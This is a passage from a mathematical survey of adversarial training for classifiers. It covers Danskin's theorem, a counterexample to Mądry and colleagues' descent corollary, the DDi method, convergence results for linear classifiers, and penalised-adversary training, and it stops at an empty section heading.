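Huang and colleagues justify the descent step by holding the worst perturbation fixed, even though the adversary may switch to another one when $\theta$ changes. John Danskin's theorem, published in the 1960s, explains why this can still give the right gradient. Mądry and colleagues relied on the theorem for the outer minimisation, but the corollary they drew from it is false.

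### Why the adversary's reaction drops out

The robust loss is an average over inputs, so a single input $x$ with label $y$ is enough to show the problem. Its loss under a perturbation $\delta$ is $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, and its robust loss is $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$.

Suppose there is one parameter, $\theta$, and $\delta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, with $g(\theta,\delta)=3+2\theta\delta-\delta^2$. For $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, so it changes whenever $\theta$ does. The robust loss is $3+\theta^2$, which has slope 1 at $\theta=0.5$. With the perturbation fixed at 0.5, the loss is $2.75+\theta$, which also has slope 1.

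The two functions differ nearby. If $\theta$ rises to 0.6, the loss at the frozen perturbation rises by 0.10 and the robust loss by 0.11, so the adversary adds 0.01 by changing the perturbation. If $\theta$ rises only to 0.51, that change accounts for 0.0001 of a total rise of 0.0101. Its share of the rise tends to zero as the step shrinks, because the loss is flat in $\delta$ at its peak and a small move away from the peak barely changes it. When the worst perturbation is on the edge of the permitted set, the loss may still slope upwards there, but only in directions that leave the set.

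Danskin's theorem makes this general. It assumes that the perturbation set $S$ is compact, which for sets of pixel changes means closed and bounded. The loss must be continuous and must have a gradient in $\theta$ at every $\delta$, and this gradient must vary continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. It does not require the loss to be convex in the parameters or concave in the perturbation. Under these assumptions the robust loss has a slope in every direction $h$:

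$$\phi'(\theta;h)\;=\;\lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}\;=\;\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta).$$

Here $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all maximisers at $\theta$. The slope of the worst-case loss in a given direction is the largest slope of the loss in that direction over all these maximisers.

If $\delta^*$ is the only maximiser, the right-hand side is $h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, so $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$ is the gradient of the robust loss. The proof bounds the change in the robust loss from $\theta$ to $\theta+th$. The perturbation $\delta^*$ is still allowed at $\theta+th$, so the robust loss rises at least as much as the loss at $\delta^*$. For the upper bound, let $\delta_t$ be a maximiser at $\theta+th$. Its loss at $\theta$ was at most $\phi(\theta)$, so the robust loss rises at most as much as the loss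 at $\delta_t$. As $t$ shrinks to 0, $\delta_t$ approaches $\delta^*$, because $S$ is compact and no other perturbation attains the maximum at $\theta$. The gradient is continuous, so both bounds, divided by $t$, converge to $h\cdot\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$.

When there are several maximisers, $\delta_t$ instead approaches one whose loss rises fastest in the direction the parameters move. This is why the formula contains a maximum, and why different directions may involve different maximisers.

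Popular statements of the theorem often leave out this complication. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states it as an equality between the gradient of the maximum and the gradient of the loss at the optimum. Ludwig Schmidt, one of Mądry's co-authors, showed the same equality on a lecture slide, noting that it was simplified but held for non-convex losses. Convexity is indeed unnecessary, but the equality requires the robust loss to have a gradient, and it may not have one where several perturbations tie for worst.

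### The corollary and its missing minus sign

Mądry and colleagues' corollary does not assume that the maximiser is unique. They claimed that, for any maximiser $\bar\delta$, if the gradient $u=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\bar\delta)$ is not zero, then $-u$ is a descent direction for the robust loss.

Their proof puts $h=u$ into Danskin's formula. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximisers, the maximum is at least $u\cdot u=\|u\|^2$, which is positive. They concluded that $-u$ is a descent direction, but the calculation only shows that moving *along* $u$ raises the robust loss. This would be enough for a smooth function, where a slope of 5 in one direction means a slope of $-5$ in the opposite one. However, Danskin's formula gives only one-sided slopes, and at a kink the function can rise in both directions, as $|\theta|$ does at zero.

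The slope that the proof should have computed is

$$\phi'(\theta;-u)\;=\;-\min_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} u\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta).$$

The directional derivative of the robust loss along $-u$ is negative exactly when the gradient at every maximiser has a positive inner product with $u$. The gradient at $\bar\delta$ is $u$ itself, so it meets this condition. If the gradient at some other maximiser has a negative inner product with $u$, a small step along $-u$ reduces the loss at $\bar\delta$ but increases it at that other maximiser, so the robust loss goes up.

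The same argument is valid when the adversary's maximum becomes a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) considers an attacker who alters both an input and a model to reach the same goal, so that both changes lower one loss. For the smallest loss over the permitted inputs, Danskin's formula has a minimum over minimisers. Setting $h=-u$ gives a value of at most $-\|u\|^2$, so $-u$ is a descent direction. The two cases differ because, where two smooth functions cross, their minimum forms a ridge, which one can descend by following either function, while their maximum forms a valley, where following one function downhill can lead up the other side.

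### Counterexamples at a minimum and away from one

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes the corollary with a one-parameter example. The loss is $\theta\delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ may be anything from $-1$ to $1$, so the robust loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$ every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so every perturbation is a maximiser. If an attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is 1, and the corollary implies that a small enough step to the left lowers the robust loss. But any step of length $t>0$ raises it from 0 to $t$. Cevher, who co-wrote the paper, reproduces the corollary with the label "proven wrong!" in the notes for his EPFL course, *Mathematics of Data* (2023).

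The corollary can also fail where the robust loss could still go down, unlike at $\theta=0$, which is already the minimum. For example, suppose there are two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the adversary has two permitted perturbations. Perturbation A gives a loss of $2a+b$ and perturbation B gives a loss of $-a+b$, so the robust loss is $\max(2a+b,\,-a+b)$. (Adding the same constant to both losses would keep them positive and change nothing else.) At the origin, A and B tie, with gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$.

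| Step from the origin | Loss under A | Loss under B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ times A's gradient, reversed: to $(-2t,-t)$ | $-5t$ | $t$ | $t$ |
| $t$ times B's gradient, reversed: to $(t,-t)$ | $t$ | $-2t$ | $t$ |
| $t$ along $(0,-1)$: to $(0,-t)$ | $-t$ | $-t$ | $-t$ |

Training on either perturbation the attack might return increases the robust loss. There is a direction that reduces the loss, but it is not the negative of the gradient at either perturbation.

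### Combining the gradients of several maximisers

Latorre and colleagues' remedy, which they call Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), computes the gradients at several maximisers per input. It then finds the shortest vector $v$ in the convex hull of these gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights, and steps in the direction $-v$.

If $v$ is the shortest vector in the hull, then $v\cdot u_i\ge\|v\|^2$ for the gradient $u_i$ at each maximiser, because otherwise moving $v$ slightly towards $u_i$ would shorten it. A step along $-v$ therefore lowers the loss at every maximiser. In the illustration, the hull is the line segment from $(2,1)$ to $(-1,1)$. Its shortest vector is $(0,1)$, which is one third of A's gradient plus two thirds of B's. The last row of the table shows a step in the opposite direction to this vector.

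When the shortest vector is zero, no direction lowers the robust loss to first order. This happens in the one-parameter counterexample, where the gradients at the maximisers fill the interval from $-1$ to $1$. DDi stays at the minimum there, but a step against a single gradient moves away from it.

The guarantee requires every maximiser, but an attack supplies only those it finds. If it misses B in the illustration, the method uses only A's gradient and the robust loss goes up. Including perturbations that are not maximisers can also make a step less effective. At $(1,0)$ the loss is 2 under A and $-1$ under B, so only A matters. Treating them as tied would still give the direction $(0,-1)$, which lowers the robust loss by 1 per unit of distance, while stepping against A's gradient lowers it by about 2.24. Running several attacks on every image is also slow, since attacks already take up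 most of the time in PGD training.

Latorre and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, training was more stable with DDi than with ordinary PGD training, and robustness rose faster in the early stages. The networks they used for this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current mini-batch. PGD training did better when the networks had rectified linear units (ReLUs) and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues report this as a limitation that current theory cannot explain.

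The restriction to smooth networks comes from the theorem's smoothness assumption, which ReLUs break. Batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the other images in the batch, so the inner problem no longer splits into one search per image. Cevher's slides for the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* present a comparison on CIFAR-10 in a setting that the theory covers, then an experiment that puts back batch normalisation, ReLUs and momentum (stepping along a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one), which the theory does not cover. Cevher thought that hand-tuning might still improve DDi.

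*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) repeats the objection to relying on a single adversarial example and outlines a version of DDi for text models. But Cevher concedes in the lecture notes that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. This seems a fair judgement so far, since PGD training does better with the components people normally use. The counterexamples show that the proof is invalid, but not how often this flaw makes real training steps go wrong.

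### Reaching a minimum without descending at every step

In the illustration, if training starts at the origin with step size $t$ and the attack returns A, the bad first step moves the parameters to $(-2t,-t)$ and raises the robust loss to $t$. B is now the only maximiser, so the next step goes to $(-t,-2t)$, where the robust loss is $-t$. B is still the worst case there, so the third step goes to $(0,-3t)$, where the loss is $-3t$. Three steps along the DDi direction from the origin end at the same point. Training on one perturbation at a time used A's gradient once and B's twice, so the average of its three gradients is the weighted average that DDi computes at each step.

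When the loss is convex in the parameters, this kind of recovery has a theory behind it. A subgradient of $\phi$ at $\theta$ is a vector $u$ for which

$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\qquad\text{for every }\theta'.$$

It is the slope of a flat surface that touches the function at $\theta$ and nowhere rises above it. A kink has many subgradients. The gradient at any maximiser $\bar\delta$ is one of them, since

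$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\; g(\theta',\bar\delta)\;\ge\; g(\theta,\bar\delta)+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\;=\;\phi(\theta)+u\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

The left inequality holds because the maximum is at least the loss at $\bar\delta$, and the middle one holds because $g$ is convex in $\theta$. Cevher's lecture also gives the full version for convex losses, in which the set of subgradients of $\phi$ equals the convex hull that DDi searches.

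A step against a subgradient may raise the loss, but if it is short enough it brings the parameters closer to a minimiser. Let $\theta^*$ be a minimiser, and let $G$ be a bound on the length of the subgradients. Expanding the square and using the definition of a subgradient gives

$$\|\theta-tu-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2-2t\big(\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^*)\big)+t^2G^2.$$

The distance falls as long as the excess loss $\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^*)$ is greater than $tG^2/2$. Summing the inequality over $K$ steps from an initial distance $R$ shows that the lowest robust loss reached exceeds the minimum by at most $R^2/(2tK)+tG^2/2$. A small enough step size $t$ and enough steps $K$ make this bound arbitrarily small. The bound holds even if the loss rises at some steps.

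In the one-parameter counterexample with a step size of 0.1, training that starts at zero moves to $-0.1$ and back again. The robust loss never exceeds 0.1, and this bound shrinks in proportion to the step size. So the false corollary causes no serious problem in the convex case, where a different theorem justifies the steps by guaranteeing convergence rather than descent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on convexity in this way when it analyses Gaussian data. It shows that the loss is convex for every perturbation, then sets the gradient at the worst perturbation to zero to find a global minimum, where the learned mean equals the true mean.

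A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the inequality that defines a subgradient can fail far from $\theta$. Convergence proofs for such losses need other arguments and usually guarantee only a nearly stationary point rather than a minimum.

### How common the kinks are

The corollary can fail only on a set of parameters of volume zero. Under Danskin's assumptions the robust loss $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, which means that its slopes are bounded near any point, so it has a gradient everywhere outside such a set. Wherever $\phi$ has a gradient, every maximiser gives that same gradient. By Danskin's formula, the slope of $\phi$ in each direction is at least the slope at each maximiser. When $\phi$ has a gradient, both slopes are linear in the direction, so applying the inequality to the opposite direction reverses it, and the two slopes must be equal. This agrees with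 Huang and colleagues' claim, which was only for almost all parameters.

However, training takes steps of finite length, so a step that starts near a kink can cross it and raise the robust loss. If the illustration starts at $(0.01, 0)$ instead of the origin, A is the only maximiser and its gradient is the true gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the robust loss still rises from 0.02 to 0.09, because the step crosses to the side where B has the higher loss. Only step sizes below 0.03 lower the robust loss. The theorem guarantees that some step size will lower it, but the largest such step size shrinks to zero as the starting point approaches the kink.

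Minimising a maximum also tends to drive the parameters towards kinks. Reducing the worst loss eventually brings it level with the next worst, and further progress then requires reducing both. In the illustration, training keeps returning to the line $a=0$, where A and B tie. The minimum in the earlier example with loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$ is also at a kink, since at $\theta=0$ the perturbations $-1$ and $1$ give the same loss.

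Ties occur even in linear classifiers. The robust logistic loss under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations contains the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. If a weight is zero, changing the corresponding input coordinate has no effect on the loss, so all permitted changes to that coordinate tie.

For networks, exact ties for the worst perturbation may be rare, but near-ties appear to be common. Cevher shows that attacks from different starting points produce clearly different perturbations of the same image, with losses concentrated around one high value, as Mądry and colleagues had also observed. With near-ties, a training step of ordinary size can change which perturbation is worst.

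Still, tied perturbations are a problem only when their parameter gradients conflict. Take a linear classifier with weights $(2,0)$, an input $(1,0.1)$ with label $+1$, and $\epsilon=0.25$. The adversary lowers the first coordinate to 0.75 and can set the second anywhere from $-0.15$ to 0.35 without changing the loss. Apart from a common negative factor, the weight gradients at the two extremes are $(0.75,-0.15)$ and $(0.75,0.35)$. Their inner product is 0.51, and every other tied pair also has a positive inner product, so a small step against any of these gradients lowers the robust loss. The corollary's conclusion is therefore correct in this example, although its proof doesn't establish it.

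Something similar holds for the last layer of many networks. With cross-entropy, the gradient for that layer's weights is the outer product of two vectors. The first contains the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct label. The second contains the previous layer's outputs. For two adversarial versions of one image, the first vectors always have a positive inner product because their entries have the same signs. If the previous layer consists of ReLUs, its outputs cannot be negative, so the second vectors cannot have a negative inner product. The last layer's gradients for the two versions therefore never conflict. Gradients for earlier layers can conflict, and this calculation does not limit how strongly.

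Averaging over a mini-batch helps as well. Let $u_i$ be the gradient used for image $i$ and $\bar u$ the average of these over the batch. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the images have other maximisers, with gradients that differ from $u_i$ by at most $D$. By Danskin's formula, the slope of the batch's robust loss along $-\bar u$ is then at most

$$-\|\bar u\|^2+p\,D\,\|\bar u\|,$$

which is negative when $pD<\|\bar u\|$. If a tenth of the images have ties and $D=2$, it is enough for the average gradient to be longer than 0.2. Early in training the gradients of different images tend to agree and this is easy to satisfy. Near a minimum they largely cancel, $\|\bar u\|$ becomes small, and ties can matter again. One would then expect the robust loss to fluctuate around a low value without settling, which smaller steps or averaging can reduce. Momentum does some of this averaging already. That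 may be one reason why DDi loses its advantage in ordinary training, though the CIFAR-10 results do not settle the question.

### When the attack misses the maximum

So far the attack has always returned an exact maximiser. For neural networks it usually doesn't, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* concedes that Danskin's theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Suppose that the true maximiser $\delta^*$ is unique, the attack returns $\tilde\delta$, and the parameter gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance between two perturbations. Then

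$$\|\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\tilde\delta)-\nabla\phi(\theta)\|\;\le\; M\,\|\tilde\delta-\delta^*\|.$$

If this error is smaller than the length of the computed gradient, the computed gradient has a positive inner product with the true one, and a small enough step against the computed gradient lowers the robust loss. So an inexact attack is good enough if it finds a perturbation near the worst-case one and the parameters are not close to a stationary point, where the gradient is short.

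In practice one can at best judge how close the attack's *loss* is to the maximum, which is a poor guide to the distance between $\tilde\delta$ and $\delta^*$ unless the peak is sharp. Strong concavity, for example, ensures that the loss falls by at least $\mu r^2/2$ at distance $r$ from the maximiser, for some positive $\mu$. If the attack's loss is within $\eta$ of the maximum, the distance is then at most $\sqrt{2\eta/\mu}$ and the gradient error at most $M\sqrt{2\eta/\mu}$. With $M=\mu=1$, a loss shortfall of 0.005 gives an error bound of 0.1, and reducing the bound to 0.01 requires a shortfall a hundred times smaller. On a flat ridge, or with two separate peaks of nearly the same height, $\tilde\delta$ may be far from $\delta^*$ even when the losses are almost equal.

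ReLUs can make the gradient wrong even when an attack stops very close to the maximiser. An attack maximises the loss, and the maximum may be on a kink, where the network has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will never encounter such points because they have measure zero, which would be reasonable if the perturbations were random. Two ReLUs can build the function $|\delta-\theta|$. Suppose the loss is $1-|\delta-\theta|$, with $\theta$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The worst perturbation is always $\delta=\theta$, exactly on the kink, and the robust loss is 1 for every $\theta$, so its true gradient is zero. An attack that stops 0.001 short of the maximiser returns a gradient of 1 or $-1$, depending on the side. A more precise attack would not reduce this error unless it hit the kink exactly.

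Mądry and colleagues also acknowledged that PGD finds local maxima, which may not be global. They proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set $S'$ within which the local maximum is global. Training would then lower the robust loss against an adversary confined to $S'$, and in particular the loss at the adversarial example that the attack found. But the robust loss over the full perturbation set can still rise, as in the example with loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$. At $\theta=0.5$ the worst perturbation is $-1$, with a loss of 2.25, but an attack that starts anywhere above 0.5 climbs to $\delta=1$, where the loss is only 0.25. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ there is $-1$, while the gradient of the robust loss is 3. A descent step using the gradient at $\delta=1$ and a step size of 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 0.6, which lowers the loss at $\delta=1$ to 0.16 but raises the robust loss to 2.56.

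A poor solution of the inner problem can also stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single ReLU, the squared loss, and one data point whose input and target are both zero. The loss at a perturbed input $x'$ is $\max(\theta x',0)^2$. For $\theta=1$ and $x'$ up to 1, the worst input is $x'=1$, where the parameter gradient is 2. At the original input, $x'=0$, the gradient with respect to the input is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there stays there. The parameter gradient is also zero at that point, so $\theta$ stays at 1, although $\theta=0$ would reduce the robust loss from 1 to 0.

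For convex losses, the value the attack attains matters more than where it lands. If $\tilde u$ is the gradient at a perturbation whose loss is within $\eta$ of the maximum, the earlier chain of inequalities still gives

$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-\eta+\tilde u\cdot(\theta'-\theta).$$

The subgradient method then works as before, except that its bound on the final excess loss grows by $\eta$. An attack that always comes within 0.01 of the maximum adds at most 0.01 to this bound, even if it returns a different perturbation every time. In the single-ReLU example, which is convex in $\theta$, the attack falls short of the maximum by 1, and training gets stuck exactly 1 above the minimum.

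Starting the attack from a random point can help when the attack sometimes finds the wrong peak. In the example with loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$ at $\theta=0.5$, a quarter of uniformly random starting points lead to the perturbation with gradient $-1$, and the rest lead to the one with gradient 3. The average gradient is 2, which is smaller than the true gradient of 3 but has the same sign. Repeated steps with fresh random starts therefore lower the robust loss on average, even though one step in four raises it.

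## Convergence proofs and hardness results

If the loss is convex in the parameters and the attack always comes close to the maximum, gradient descent on adversarial examples brings the robust loss close to its minimum. Linear classifiers meet both conditions, since cross-entropy is convex in their weights and a formula gives the worst perturbation exactly. For these classifiers, one can also derive how fast training converges and which of the many low-loss classifiers it finds. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, and existing convergence proofs for them assume very wide layers, very small perturbations or a different adversary.

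### Linear classifiers on separable data

Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied two-class data that some linear classifier separates without error. They measured robustness by the margin, here the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example:

$$\min_i \frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|_2}.$$

Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that any weights achieve. An $\ell_2$ adversary with budget $\epsilon$ cannot make a classifier whose margin is greater than $\epsilon$ err on any training example. So when $\epsilon<\gamma$, some classifier resists every permitted attack on the training set. The remaining question is how long training takes to find one.

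Their procedure computes the exact worst perturbation of every example, takes one gradient step on the logistic loss, and repeats. The loss it reduces is the average of $\ln(1+\exp(\epsilon\|w\|_2-y\,(w\cdot x)))$. This function has a kink only at $w=0$, where all perturbations tie, and Charles and colleagues proved that training soon leaves that point and stays a fixed distance away from it. With inputs of length at most 1 and a small enough constant step size $\eta$, the robust training loss after $t$ steps is at most of order

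$$\frac{\ln^2 t}{\eta\,t\,(\gamma-\epsilon)^2}.$$

The general theory of subgradient steps guarantees only a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, because it has to allow for kinks anywhere.

A low enough loss also guarantees a large margin. If one of the $n$ training examples is still vulnerable, its worst-case loss is at least $\ln 2$, so the average is at least $\ln 2/n$. Once the average falls below this, the attack fails on every example. The number of steps required grows only slightly faster than $n/(\eta(\gamma-\epsilon)^2)$, although $\eta$ must also shrink as $\epsilon$ approaches $\gamma$.

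The perceptron, an old algorithm that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake, shows most simply why so few steps are enough. In the adversarial version, whenever an example $x$ with label $y$ is vulnerable, the algorithm adds $yx-\epsilon w/\|w\|_2$ to the weights, which is the label times the worst altered input. Let $w^*$ be a vector of length 1 with margin $\gamma$. Every update raises $w\cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma-\epsilon$. It also raises the squared length of $w$ by at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$, because the altered input was on the wrong side of the boundary. After $K$ updates starting from zero,

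$$K(\gamma-\epsilon)\;\le\; w\cdot w^*\;\le\;\|w\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{K}\,(1+\epsilon),$$

so $K$ is at most $\big((1+\epsilon)/(\gamma-\epsilon)\big)^2$. With $\gamma=1$ this allows 9 updates at $\epsilon=0.5$ and 361 at $\epsilon=0.9$.

Ordinary gradient descent also ends up with a large margin on separable data, but it can take extremely long. Suppose the only training example is $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, so that $\gamma=1$, and the weights start at $(0,10)$. The gradient never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. For a margin of 0.9 the first weight has to reach 20.6, which takes more than 900 million steps of size 1. Training against an adversary with $\epsilon=0.9$ also shrinks the second weight, and reaches a margin of 0.91 after 13 steps of the same size, even though such steps are larger than the theorem allows. (For a starting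 weight $c$, the lower bound that Charles and colleagues print for ordinary training has $c/(1-\epsilon)$ in the exponent. This is too large. The exponent should be about $c\,\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, so the number of steps is still exponential in $c$.)

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied which classifier training finds. On separable data, scaling up the weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no finite minimum and only the direction of the weights matters. With the exponential loss, $\exp(-y\,(w\cdot x))$, both ordinary training and training against an $\ell_2$ adversary with $\epsilon<\gamma$ converge to the direction with the largest margin. The error, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle to that direction, shrinks like $1/\log^2 T$ over $T$ steps of ordinary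 training. Adversarial training reduces it to about $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ if $\epsilon$ is set below $\gamma$ by a gap of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$.

That proviso is hard to meet because it requires knowing the largest margin before training. The fast rate is also specific to $\ell_2$ perturbations. For other norms, training converges to the classifier with the largest $\ell_2$ margin after the adversary has perturbed every example. The proven error is of order $\log n/\log t$, which shrinks more slowly than the error of ordinary training. If $\epsilon$ is larger than the largest margin in the adversary's norm, no linear classifier can resist every attack. The robust loss then has a single finite minimiser, which also minimises the ordinary loss plus a suitable multiple of a norm of the weights.

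Li and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell twos from nines in MNIST, using 20 steps of PGD for the attack. Adversarial training reduced the loss on the *unaltered* training images faster than ordinary training did, as in the linear theory. The advantage shrank as they widened the network. They suggest that wider networks have larger margins and so need larger perturbations, but they have no proof for networks.

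### Best responses and small gradient steps

In these results the learner takes one small step between attacks. Charles and colleagues instead analysed a learner that keeps all earlier adversarial examples and, after each attack, picks some linear classifier that classifies them and the original data correctly. With two training points in $d$ dimensions, its margin can stay below a small value $\rho$ for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in $d\rho^2/(\gamma+\rho)^2$. This is because the adversarial examples made against one poor classifier rule out only classifiers that point in nearly the same direction, and a high-dimensional space has exponentially many well-separated directions.

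The theorem pessimistically assumes that the learner may pick the worst classifier that fits the data. A support vector machine, which picks the separator with the largest margin, would immediately find the best classifier for the two original points. The theorem shows that fitting all past adversarial examples perfectly is not enough by itself.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, found a case in which training never settles at all. They treat adversarial training as a game in which each player in turn makes a best response. The adversary picks the worst perturbations for the current model, and the learner then picks the model with the lowest loss on those perturbed data. In symbols, with $\delta_t$ standing for the perturbations of all the examples in round $t$, the learner's best response and a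 gradient step of size $\eta$ are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L(\theta,\delta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,\delta_t).$$

The gradient step uses $\delta_t$ only near $\theta_t$, where it is the worst perturbation or close to it, whereas the best response minimises the loss under $\delta_t$ over every possible $\theta$, including models for which $\delta_t$ is harmless.

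A single feature is enough to show the difference. Let the feature be $0.1$ for label $+1$ and $-0.1$ for label $-1$, let the adversary move it by up to 0.2, and let the loss be $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\,x)+0.05\,w^2$. A positive weight then always gives wrong answers under attack, and so does a negative one, so the robust loss is lowest at $w=0$. Best responses never get there:

| Round | Weight before the attack | Feature after the attack | Best response |
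|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3$ | $-0.1\,y$ | $-1$ |
| 2 | $-1$ | $0.3\,y$ | $3$ |
| 3 | $3$ | $-0.1\,y$ | $-1$ |

Each time, the attack gives the feature the opposite sign to the weight, and the learner then flips the weight's sign. If the learner instead takes one gradient step of size 0.1 after each new attack, the weight falls from 3 to zero in about 140 steps and then stays within 0.03 of zero. With five steps per attack, the weight still stays around zero but moves up to about 0.15 away.

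Balcan and colleagues prove that adversarial training can fail to converge for linear classifiers with many features. They assume that the features are independent given the label $y$ and that feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. They call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\epsilon$, so that the adversary can move its mean to zero or beyond. When the adversary and learner alternate best responses, a positive weight on such a feature becomes zero or negative in the next round, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. If there are enough non-robust features, $\epsilon$ is more than twice their means, and the penalty on the weights is strong enough, the learner keeps relying on these features and the weights do not converge.

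The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The learner's weights are the same at every equilibrium. They are zero on all non-robust features, and they also minimise the robust loss. At equilibrium, the adversary shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to make its mean zero, so the learner gains nothing by giving it a positive or negative weight. A larger shift would not raise the loss of a classifier that ignores the feature, but the learner could then lower its loss by giving the feature a weight of the opposite sign.

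In a test on artificial data, one feature agreed with the label 70% of the time. Another 2,000 features were only weakly predictive, with means of 0.01, and an attacker could shift each by up to 0.02. Training that alternated between attacking the model and fitting it to the perturbed data gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% robust accuracy. When the formula for the worst perturbation was substituted into the loss and the result minimised directly, standard and robust accuracy were both 70%.

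The most informative experiment varies the number of gradient steps between attacks. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, with $\epsilon=64/255$. With one step per attack, the alternating method was about as robust as direct minimisation. With two steps its robust accuracy was 10 points lower, and with three almost 20 points lower. Danskin's theorem predicts the one-step result, which they call surprising, because the first step after an attack is the same in both methods unless several perturbations tie for worst. The second step uses a perturbation computed for the old weights. The non-convergence theorem therefore does not count against the procedure of Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which takes only one step between attacks.

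### Penalising the perturbation

For networks, the attack itself becomes the main difficulty. Sinha and colleagues make it tractable by changing what the adversary maximises. Their adversary may move an input as far as it likes, but has to pay for the distance:

$$\phi_\lambda(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big].$$

Training minimises the average of $\phi_\lambda$ over the data. Suppose again that the input gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. The loss can then curve upwards by at most $\beta$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by $\lambda$. If $\lambda>\beta$, the expression in brackets curves downwards everywhere by at least $\lambda-\beta$, which makes it strongly concave. It has one peak and no other stationary points, and gradient ascent approaches that peak at a geometric rate. (In their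 experiments Sinha and colleagues leave out the factor one half, which halves the penalty required.)

Because the maximiser is unique and changes smoothly with the parameters, the penalised loss has no kinks.

The earlier loss $(\theta-\delta)^2$ has $\beta=2$. With $\lambda=4$, the penalised adversary maximises $(\theta-\delta)^2-2\delta^2$ by choosing $\delta=-\theta$, which gives $\phi_\lambda=2\theta^2$. This is smooth, whereas the adversary confined to the interval from $-1$ to $1$ produced the loss $(|\theta|+1)^2$, which has a kink at its minimum. But the penalised adversary is much weaker near the solution. It moves the input by only 0.5 at $\theta=0.5$ and not at all at $\theta=0$.

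For networks the loss is not convex in the parameters, and the guarantee is correspondingly modest. Suppose every attack comes within $\kappa$ of the penalised maximum, and let $M$ bound how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. With a suitable step size, the average squared length of the penalised loss's gradient over $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent is at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus

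$$\frac{2M^2\kappa}{\lambda-\beta}.$$

This second term is the square of the gradient error found earlier for a sharply peaked inner problem. It does not accumulate over time, so a slightly inexact attack does limited harm. But the theorem only shows that training approaches a stationary point, where the penalised loss may still be high. If the loss is convex in the parameters, Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges to the minimum, also at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

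The penalised loss gives a bound for ordinary adversaries as well. By definition, no input $x'$ can have a loss above $\phi_\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2$, so an adversary who may move the input by at most $r$ can cause a loss of at most

$$\phi_\lambda(\theta;x,y)+\frac{\lambda r^2}{2}.$$

In the example with $\theta=0.5$ and $r=1$, the true worst loss is 2.25. The bound is 2.5 for $\lambda=4$ and exactly 2.25 for $\lambda=3$. Computing the bound requires the true maximum of the penalised loss, which gradient ascent can find when $\lambda>\beta$. Sinha and colleagues prove a similar bound for adversaries limited in how far they can move the inputs on average, and extend it from the training data to the underlying distribution.

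The method works best for small perturbations. Sinha and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with smooth exponential linear units instead of ReLUs, and the penalised problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. It resisted small PGD attacks better than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples, but did worse against large perturbations. Making the adversary stronger requires lowering the penalty $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ falls below $\beta$, the guarantee no longer holds and, as they acknowledge, their method becomes a heuristic like the others. ReLU networks generally have no finite $\beta$, so the theorem doesn't apply to them however large the penalty.

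### Very wide networks

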